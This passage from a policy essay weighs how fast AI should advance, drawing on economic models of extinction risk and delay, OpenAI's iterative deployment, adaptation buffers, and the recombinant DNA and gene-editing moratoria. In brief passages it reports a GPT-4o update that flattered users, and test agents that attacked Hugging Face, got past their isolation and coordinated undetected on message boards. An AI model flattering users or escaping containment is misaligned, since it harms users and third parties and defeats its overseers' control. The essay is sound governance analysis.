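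His model is much less informative about extreme dangers. It assumes a second period in which to act on what was learned in the first, and Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He associates catastrophic harm mainly with artificial general intelligence, which he distinguishes from present AI. If the first sign of harm were an irreversible loss of control, learning by doing would come too late. Smaller, earlier failures might still be informative, but only if they resembled the large one.

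*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal information. The company may know more than the regulator. It also has more reason to gamble than society does, because it captures a large part of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises as it learns more. The paper's first theorem shows that, when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants, this cap gives the best worst-case result of all the taxes and limits the regulator could set. If the company stays below the cap, it has either seen bad news or chosen to keep its options open. The regulator can leave it alone, because news that deters a company so keen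 to expand should worry society even more. If the company wants to go too fast, the cap stops it.

The second theorem shows that the adaptive limit is the only policy that offers this guarantee and remains worth following at every later stage. A regulator may announce a strict policy and later prefer a laxer one, and a company that foresees this will plan around it. The adaptive limit avoids this problem because each cap is what the regulator would choose anyway with the information it has by then. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning that comes from research and development itself, and recommended a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

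These theorems support a cap that changes with the evidence, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it. The best cap might be so loose that it never slows anyone. The guarantee also requires the regulator to observe how far the company has scaled up. With AI, a regulator could measure the computing power behind a model, but better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. Still, an adjustable cap seems better than a fixed date, since nobody can know in advance when the important evidence will arrive.

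### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries the same risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

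Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

(annual extinction risk) × (value of a year of life) ≤ (annual growth)

The value of a year of life is measured in years of average consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the value is roughly 6. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent, which is less than 10 percent, so society should run the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, and society should not start.

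People who grow richer have more to lose, so at some point they should stop. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit. Jones gives these results for an annual risk of 1 percent.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
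| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula puts wellbeing at 6 today and caps it at 7, however much people consume. Nobody with those preferences should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even for unlimited wealth. With a risk aversion of 1, running the AI for 40 years raises wellbeing from 6 to 10 for those who survive. The chance of survival is 67 percent, so expected wellbeing is 6.7, which is still better than 6.

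People with different incomes should therefore disagree about how much risk from AI to accept. If risk aversion is 2, someone with average consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 percent. Someone with half the average should accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice the average less than 0.8 percent. This is a reason to doubt that one speed would suit everybody.

However, Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also lengthens lives. Extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away.

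Jones calls his figures for the risk "completely made up", and they deserve little reliance because the model's recommendation drops from 40 years of use to none when the annual risk rises from 1 to 2 percent. The simple model also leaves out safety work, so the risk per year of use never falls and the model gives no reason to pause and resume later. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post about Jones's paper, extends the model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the post's table of optimal pauses. The corrected table shows that pausing is best in some cases where the original did not.

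### How productive is safety research?

The worked example assumes that safety work halves the risk every year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In his model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Before knowing how productive the safety research is, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no new capability will arrive more than a year late. The regulator limits the delay because a longer one could let a rival take the lead.

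Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. Operating a powerful AI system adds risk every month, while training a stronger one adds risk with each advance, however slowly it comes. Spreading the same advances over more months increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. In Gan's model, slowing down therefore increases the total risk by itself, and a delay helps only if the company uses it for safety research.

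Gan's numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive work, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. The permitted delay of 12 months would extend this to 30 months. Gan then calculates how much safety research the promises require.

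1. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity.
3. The safety research therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30.
4. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, it takes more than 30 months, and no schedule can keep both promises.

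Gan proposes that the company first spend a year putting all its computing power into safety, then develop its models at the original speed. Computing power quadruples during that year, so research on capabilities afterwards needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers receive no service for the 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and customers lose only 4.1 percent.

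These results help show what a regulator would need to know, but they are very weak forecasts. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan derives his figure from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that requiring safety cases would cut the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent. He also assumes that the company obeys the rules, that computing power keeps growing regardless of them, and that the danger ends once the strongest model arrives.

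The plan also works only if what researchers learn from weaker models still applies to stronger ones. Amodei's comparison with studying bacteria suggests it may not. If he is right, a company that did its safety research first would spend the year learning the wrong things. Gan finds that keeping both promises may then require much more productive research, but he warns against waiting too long, since a late pause can't undo a risk the company has already taken.

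### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes into account the deaths that might occur because of delay, which the other models mostly leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares launching it to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

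He first compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. When x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives them more years if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends a good deal on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent. That is still far more risk than most people would accept from a new medicine, though most people who take a medicine aren't otherwise certain to die.

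Bostrom also calculates the best delay, because a choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch. In his model, people die at a steady rate until the launch, while safety work gradually reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. As in the worked example, the best launch date is earlier when safety work is either very fast or very slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

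Many of Bostrom's results favour moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause lets researchers study the system they are about to release, but by then the company already has a dangerous system that somebody could steal or launch early. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

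His timing model probably overstates the harm from a short delay if it uses the 40-year figure. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5 percent die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are far from the age at which they are likely to die. Over a few years of delay, the number of lives lost would be less than a third of what the constant rate implies. The delay would also do less harm if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing first.

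The larger limitation is that Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that an overall judgment would depend on other important factors too. He had planned a second analysis that counted future people, but set it aside. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström objects that the paper argues for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. "Accelerationism" describes Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly better than his advice to pause before using it. But readers who remember only the 97 percent figure could easily take the paper as support for never pausing.

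### Why the answers differ

The best speed depends most on whether future generations count. If only people now alive matter, the main drawback of waiting is that some of them die before the launch. If everyone who might ever live matters, those deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake, and the main drawback is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, ruins the future during the wait. The table shows how big the difference is, using the worked example's 10 percent starting risk and an invented 0.1 percent yearly risk of such a disaster.

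| What a year of delay costs | Best delay if the risk halves every year | Best delay if it halves every five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (steady death rate, 40 years left on average) | 1.5 years | None |
| 0.75% (actual world death rate) | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.1% (risk of another disaster, all future people count) | 6.1 years | 19 years |

In this example, counting future people favours waiting only because the other risks are small. If the world faced a serious danger that superintelligence could prevent, the same moral view would favour an earlier launch.

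A lower discount rate, which means caring more about the future, can favor going faster, favor going slower or make no difference, depending on the model. In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the benefit is centuries of extra life and the risk is immediate. But if life after the launch would also be far better than life now, impatience can become a reason to hurry. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people who care less about the future should adopt the technology sooner, because the possible damage would go on for decades. In Jones's simple model, the discount rate has no effect because it scales the gains and the losses equally.

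Reversibility and the source of learning matter together, and for AI both depend on how a company releases its model. Gans's argument for early use is strong for a model that the company can switch off, at least for harms that people would notice and survive. The case for waiting is much stronger if the company plans to publish the model's weights. Giving a few outside testers access first falls between the two, since the company learns less than it would from general use but can stop more easily. The formal models therefore support taking reversible steps faster than irreversible ones, and give little support to a single speed for everything a company does.

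## Can society prepare for AI while it advances at full speed?

Supporters of developing AI at full speed while preparing for it argue that a new model changes little until many people use it. Wide use takes years, and society may learn more in those years than it would by waiting for a delayed model. Delay would also postpone benefits to people who are sick or poor now. Most supporters want rules, safety research and public spending, unlike accelerationists, who trust markets to guide the technology. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that accelerationism "completely neglects the need for social innovation". This objection applies to supporters of parallel preparation only if they fail to carry it out.

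### Releasing models in steps

OpenAI releases a series of stronger and stronger models, sees how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next, a method it calls iterative deployment. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments for moving fast, including that it may make progress smoother and that safety research works best shortly before the dangerous system exists.

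The method worked well in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and praised bad ideas, a problem the company's tests had missed. Users noticed it within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In Gans's model, early use is better in cases like this, because the harm showed up only in use and the company could reverse the change.

Iterative deployment protects society only if a model's harms appear early and in a mild form, and if people can respond before the next model arrives. OpenAI can reverse a bad update in days, but a school that redesigns its exams because of one model needs at least a term, and by then its pupils may have a stronger model.

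*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position as of April. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, writes that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. But he adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when the company will have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further with our work".

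OpenAI's *Ten years* calls the strategy one of the company's best decisions ever. This praise is weak evidence for the strategy, because a company with large bills has a reason to release models whether or not society learns from them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* makes a similar point about the April statement, which also justifies OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power.

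OpenAI then slowed down further. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites that attack and early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. The company paused part of its training for two weeks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI explained that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow." Releasing models in steps does not reduce those risks, because they arise before release.

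Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September. He wants AI to develop only as quickly as confidence in its safety allows, with coordinated slowdowns when necessary, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He also worries that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, as quoted in the Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, still calls it imperative to build smarter AI, but proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI, which made iterative deployment famous, now treats it as one part of a policy that looks more like pacing.

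### Slow adoption as preparation time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that society has time to prepare even if nobody slows the research. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides this transformation into four stages.

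1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
3. Early adopters try the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organisations adapt, perhaps until everyone has highly personalised software.

Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. Hospitals have reason to be careful. The essay describes a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Faster invention does little to shorten these later stages.

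*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They propose resilience, which means strengthening the defences and institutions that limit damage, whatever its source. For example, a model that drafts an email can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank can still stop the fraud. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, and not laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

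The evidence on adoption mostly supports them. In US Census Bureau surveys that asked firms the same question, the share using AI rose from about 18 to about 22 percent in eight months. Half of firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, or in a little under three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Even then, a firm may use AI for only one small task. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The journalist Derek Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable.

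But people don't necessarily gain experience with AI during the time that slow adoption gives them. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it quadrupled during those eight months. A firm that first adopts AI in 2028 will start with a 2028 model, having learned nothing from the weaker ones. Criminals also adopt AI faster than hospitals, because they don't have to protect patients or satisfy a regulator.

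Governments may also waste the time they have to prepare. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and that his own bank still can't build a chatbot that reliably sorts out a funds transfer. Yet he concludes that society isn't ready for AI on a large scale. He lists workable policies, such as taxing companies' use of AI and giving them credits for training employees, but few governments have adopted them. He therefore sees a slowdown in building data centres as a way to gain time.

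Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, worries that the people who need the most time to adapt to AI have the least. El Cronista reports his example of a worker who earns $20 an hour and loses the job to a robot that costs $10. Gates expects AI to affect fields such as law, medicine and software within about a decade. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he doubts that one is feasible, so he sees preparing society while AI advances as a fallback.

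### Harm that doesn't depend on wide use

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through wide use. The Hugging Face attack required no adoption, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. The Straits Times reports that the agents coordinated through message boards without anyone detecting it.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises the same problem on a larger scale. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that can do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Banks and hospitals can't slow this by adopting AI late, because it happens inside AI companies. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this objection stronger than it was in 2025.

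*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, says that Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out superintelligence but reject scenarios in which it arrives suddenly in the next few years. They expect invention and adoption to feed back into each other, with many limits on how fast this can happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also say that their thesis would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on the power of these systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". For example, an agent without access to a bank's payment system can't move the bank's money, however clever it is.

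This second reply is good advice, but it is hard to carry out. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, and the barriers failed. Its engineers have to build and test better barriers before the next model runs, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives them no extra time. For a developer's internal systems, then, the argument supports waiting until the barriers work, which is a form of pacing.

The programmer Jeremy Howard would narrow the gap between AI companies and everyone else by opening up access. Willison (2026) quotes his view that when a company keeps its best model for its own research, it both advances the frontier and concentrates power. Howard's answer to AI self-improvement is to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", not to slow it down. Outsiders could then study the strongest models, but attackers could too, without waiting for the capability to spread.

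### The TIME essay against pacing

*The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), published in TIME on September 28, responded to that month's calls for a slowdown. Ravi Kumar S is chief executive of Cognizant, which helps other businesses install and run AI. Cognizant's *The AI Builder Brief* (2026) lists two colleagues, Babak Hodjat and Jeff DeMarrais, as his co-authors. According to its summary, the three oppose a coordinated pause and expect AI's future to lie in networks of specialised agents under human governance, rather than one all-powerful system.

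Kumar's slogan is "advance and control". He wants companies to start with high-volume work that has structured inputs, clear outcomes and fast feedback, and to build in controls before expanding. Matching invoices to deliveries would qualify, since an accountant could find a mistake within days and correct the payment. Cognizant's researchers have built a few such controls. One checks a robot's planned actions against encoded laws before it moves, and made the robot about six times more likely to follow the rules. Another lets agents negotiate freely while ordinary code controls prices, budgets and settlement.

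These rules are sensible for an accounts department, but they would keep society safe while AI advances at full speed only if the main dangers came from the companies that deploy AI, and if models stayed within the boundaries those companies set. A business that supervises its invoice agent perfectly has no control over what happens inside OpenAI's test environment. The argument is also stronger against a halt than against pacing as Amodei defines it, since he too wants the field to keep moving.

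Kumar has a financial interest in adoption. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that the company has more than 8,500 AI engagements and that Kumar described its growth areas as "a multibillion-dollar opportunity". In The New Indian Express' *AI investment outpacing business outcomes*, he also says that the value businesses get from AI is "way below the capability" and that Cognizant intends to close this gap. This weakens his case, because if businesses can't yet use what today's models can do, they would lose little by waiting a short time for stronger ones.

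### Adaptation buffers

In 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a more specific source of time to prepare. When a dangerous AI capability first appears, she argued, only a few companies with huge budgets can produce it. Costs then fall until many others can too, so efforts to keep it from spreading eventually fail. But governments and companies can use the interval before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. For instance, if a frontier model became able to help someone make a pathogen, suppliers of synthetic DNA could tighten their screening of orders before groups with fewer resources had such a model.

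For this to work, somebody has to recognise the capability when it first appears and tell the people who can defend against it. Those defenders then have to finish their work within the buffer.

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long society has to prepare. The research group Epoch AI estimates this lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In 2024, Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months on various benchmarks, so the gap may be shrinking, although the measures differ. Even California's SB 53, the fastest of the laws compared earlier, took longer than both recent estimates.

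The buffer is more useful for repairing software. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital systems, suppliers need two months to write a fix, and 15 percent of hospitals install it each month after that. With a four-month buffer, 30 percent of hospitals have the fix by the time open models can find the flaw too, compared with 75 percent with a seven-month buffer. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a few months can matter when the defence is already under way.

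A developer can lengthen the buffer by warning defenders before it releases a model. In the example, three months' warning has the same effect as open models arriving three months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have done something similar by limiting access to their strongest models. The Straits Times reported in September that OpenAI had chosen a limited release for GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities, and that Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public for similar reasons. Strictly speaking, limiting access in this way is a form of pacing, applied to release.

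The estimates of how long open models take to catch up are averages across tests, so the lag may be shorter for one dangerous skill and longer for another. If someone stole a model's weights, the buffer would end at once. The buffer also starts only when the capability first exists, so it gives no protection from the developer's own systems.

### Adapting society and speeding up its defences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, describes work that society could do in this time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of use. They want it to complement efforts to slow or restrict AI, which get harder as more developers can build it and which also block good uses. Society can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage afterward.

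When fraudsters clone voices, for example, governments can deter them through prosecution, banks can delay unusual payments, and victims can be compensated. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule gives banks a reason to stop these frauds whether a human or an AI makes the phone call, so it doesn't need revising when voice cloning improves. But it took effect eight years after a consumer group formally complained to the regulator. This kind of adaptation can work very well but take longer than AI developers are likely to allow.

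Another way to gain time is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Altman wants AI companies to use their models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as hacking abilities grow. He also wants defences that work against any pathogen, since AI might make new pathogens easier to create. Better ventilation and masks, for example, can be used before anyone has identified the disease.

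This strategy requires defenders to get good tools before attackers do and to use them quickly. In August 2025, DARPA, the American defence research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that repair software. In the final, the systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and fixed 68 percent. An attacker needs only one of the flaws that remain, and the fixes still have to reach the computers that run the software. Biological defences take longer, because somebody has to manufacture them and install them in buildings.

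Full speed has an advantage for these technologies, because a stronger model can find flaws that an older one misses. This is a better reason to give defenders early access to a new model than to release it generally.

### The cost of delay to the sick and the poor

If AI will cure diseases, delaying it by a year means some people will die who could have been cured. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* treats the danger from AI mainly as the possible death of the eight billion people now alive, and argues that this must be weighed against AI's potential to save and improve billions of lives. Bostrom's calculation of deaths from delay has a similar basis. Both arguments support full speed only if the risk is low or safety work achieves little, so neither shows that every delay is bad.

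The harm from delaying AI also depends on whether AI development is the slowest step in delivering its benefits. If AI designs promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, the drugs queue for trials, and a year's delay in AI development need not delay any patient's treatment as long as the queue lasts. If researchers have run out of good candidates, patients wait the full year longer.

For the poor, the delay is often in funding or delivering treatment. Drugs have been able to cure most tuberculosis for decades, but the disease still kills more than a million people a year. A better AI model might produce a shorter treatment or a vaccine, which would help a great deal, but a clinic without staff would still struggle to provide it. Gates likewise thinks AI can improve lives at any income level, "but it won't do it automatically".

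The argument that slow adoption protects society weakens the argument that delay does harm. If businesses and hospitals take ten years to absorb a new model, society has more time to prepare, but a few months' delay in frontier development also harms patients less. Delay does the most harm where people adopt AI quickly, which is also where society has the least time to prepare. Individual products can still differ, and a medical tool that works now should not have to wait for rules about hacking agents.

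### Setting aside money for AI's problems

Advancing AI at full speed is easier to defend if preparation is adequately funded. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. The proposed share is more than six times the 5 percent that the Human Genome Project's ELSI programme received from NIH.

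No major AI company or government seems to have adopted the one-third rule. The closest was an earlier promise by OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team with four years to work out how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his group had been struggling for computing power, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

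Others have promised money without fixing a share. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to its AI taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to protection against AI's risks, but did not say how much would go to each. In his April statement, Altman promised "significant use" of the Foundation's resources for such protection, but he gave no figure either.

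A fixed share of the budget would be harder to check at an AI company than it was at NIH, which paid for ELSI work through separate grants. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count much of its ordinary product work as safety research. An auditor would need a strict definition of safety research and access to the company's accounts. Spending a third of the budget inside AI companies also wouldn't train inspectors or support people who lose their jobs.

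Gates proposes a different source of money for addressing the social problems. Companies that replace workers with robots would contribute financially to the system. He also proposes that governments keep a "human reserve" of jobs for people. The levy would grow with the number of workers replaced, even if research budgets didn't grow. But a legislature would have to pass it first, and the ELSI programme's experience suggests that funding good policy proposals does little to speed up legislation.

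## Should AI be halted, and what do past moratoria show?

The genome project went ahead, but biologists have twice called for a halt to other genetic work. In 1974 they stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and resumed most of them within a year under safety rules. In 2015 they asked for a halt to editing genes that children would inherit. That halt still largely stands, although one scientist broke it in 2018. A halt on AI would have to restrain an industry with billions of dollars in revenue, which neither of these did.

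### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford and including Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain could escape and make people ill.

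Berg's group had no legal authority, but the field was small and most of its members depended on government grants. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, but a few experiments remained off limits. They also wanted "biological containment", meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent much of the following year creating such a strain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter, and could withdraw grants from institutions that ignored them.

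Biologists used the halt to answer a narrow question, how to keep altered bacteria inside the laboratory. Most of the evidence that the danger was small came later, from biologists working under NIH guidelines that in effect paced the research. They found, for instance, that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. NIH relaxed the guidelines considerably in January 1979 and several more times by 1982, when most experiments no longer needed its approval.

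The rules slowed some useful work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert took his Harvard team to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, but the attempt failed. A rival team working with Genentech, a new biotechnology company, succeeded with a chemically synthesized gene, which the rules treated more leniently.

The guidelines also did not bind anyone who worked without public money. According to The Nation, a New Jersey fertility clinic announced in 2001 that some of its babies carried genes from three adults. The clinic had no duty to consult NIH's committee, and the Food and Drug Administration had to step in afterward.

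Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) compares Asilomar with AI and concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. The timing of Genentech's founding supports this. Its founders started the company in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar, so the scientists who paused their experiments in 1974 had no investors.

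### Heritable genome editing

Changing the DNA in a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, while changing it in the germline (eggs, sperm or early embryos) also affects the patient's descendants. Hanna credits *Splicing Life*, a report by a presidential commission in the early 1980s, with making this distinction clear to policymakers. They could then let gene therapy for patients proceed without settling the harder question of whether to allow germline changes.

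Eric Lander, who ran one of the genome project's main laboratories, proposed an absolute ban on germline changes in 2000. He was not sure they would always be wrong, but he wanted society to have to "repeal a ban when it thought it was time", as The Nation quotes him. Watson answered "Disaster" when asked about the idea, and he thought germline engineering might one day save people from something like AIDS.

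The question became practical with CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. In spring 2015, biologists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Science* for a hold on clinical use of heritable editing while laboratory research continued. That December, an international summit declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad social consensus. Neither group could enforce its view, but the same month Congress forbade the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials of heritable editing, and it has renewed the ban year after year.

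In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese ministry guidelines already prohibited this but specified no real penalty. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China's criminal code has explicitly covered such experiments since 2021.

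In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Lander and Berg, asked governments to pledge not to permit heritable gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plans internationally, and judged that its own people broadly agreed. Governments never jointly adopted this pledge, but dozens of countries already had national bans. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium.

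The time has been useful. In 2020 several teams that had edited embryos in the laboratory, without starting a pregnancy, reported that CRISPR could destroy large parts of a chromosome. A halt that also covered research would have prevented that discovery.

### The questions that experts set aside

*Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) argues that Asilomar is a poor model. The scientists there reached agreement partly by setting aside three subjects: the release of engineered organisms into the environment, biological weapons, and the ethics of engineering people. All three are still in dispute decades later. Members of NIH's committee later tried to lift the prohibition on releasing such organisms without an environmental assessment, because they considered the matter purely technical. In 2012 a Dutch team sought to publish its work,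 funded with American public money, on a flu virus that could cause a pandemic. Scientific reviewers had failed, over several rounds, to question whether anyone should do the experiment.

Jasanoff and colleagues think the 2015 call repeated the mistake, because it assumed that experts must first educate the public and that more research would show whether editing children is right. They think parents and citizens should decide that, and that public discussion should continue after a moratorium ends. A halt without such discussion, they write, "narrows our understanding of risks and bypasses democracy".

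It is fair to criticize the 1975 Asilomar meeting for leaving out the ethics of human engineering, but a meeting that tried to settle them might have agreed on nothing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved the public without delaying research indefinitely. In 1976 its city council suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents heard evidence. After several months the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions, which the council made law in February 1977. But the panel was judging a local safety question, which is far easier than deciding whether people should ever edit their descendants' genes.

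The first well-known call to pause AI drew a similar complaint. Critics including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell said that it focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored existing misuse of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### Six months, until a condition holds, or forever

That call was an open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists supported the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

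No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month. A pause would have restrained hardly anyone. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and most other companies were still trying to match GPT-4.

Later proposals ask for much more.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
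| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
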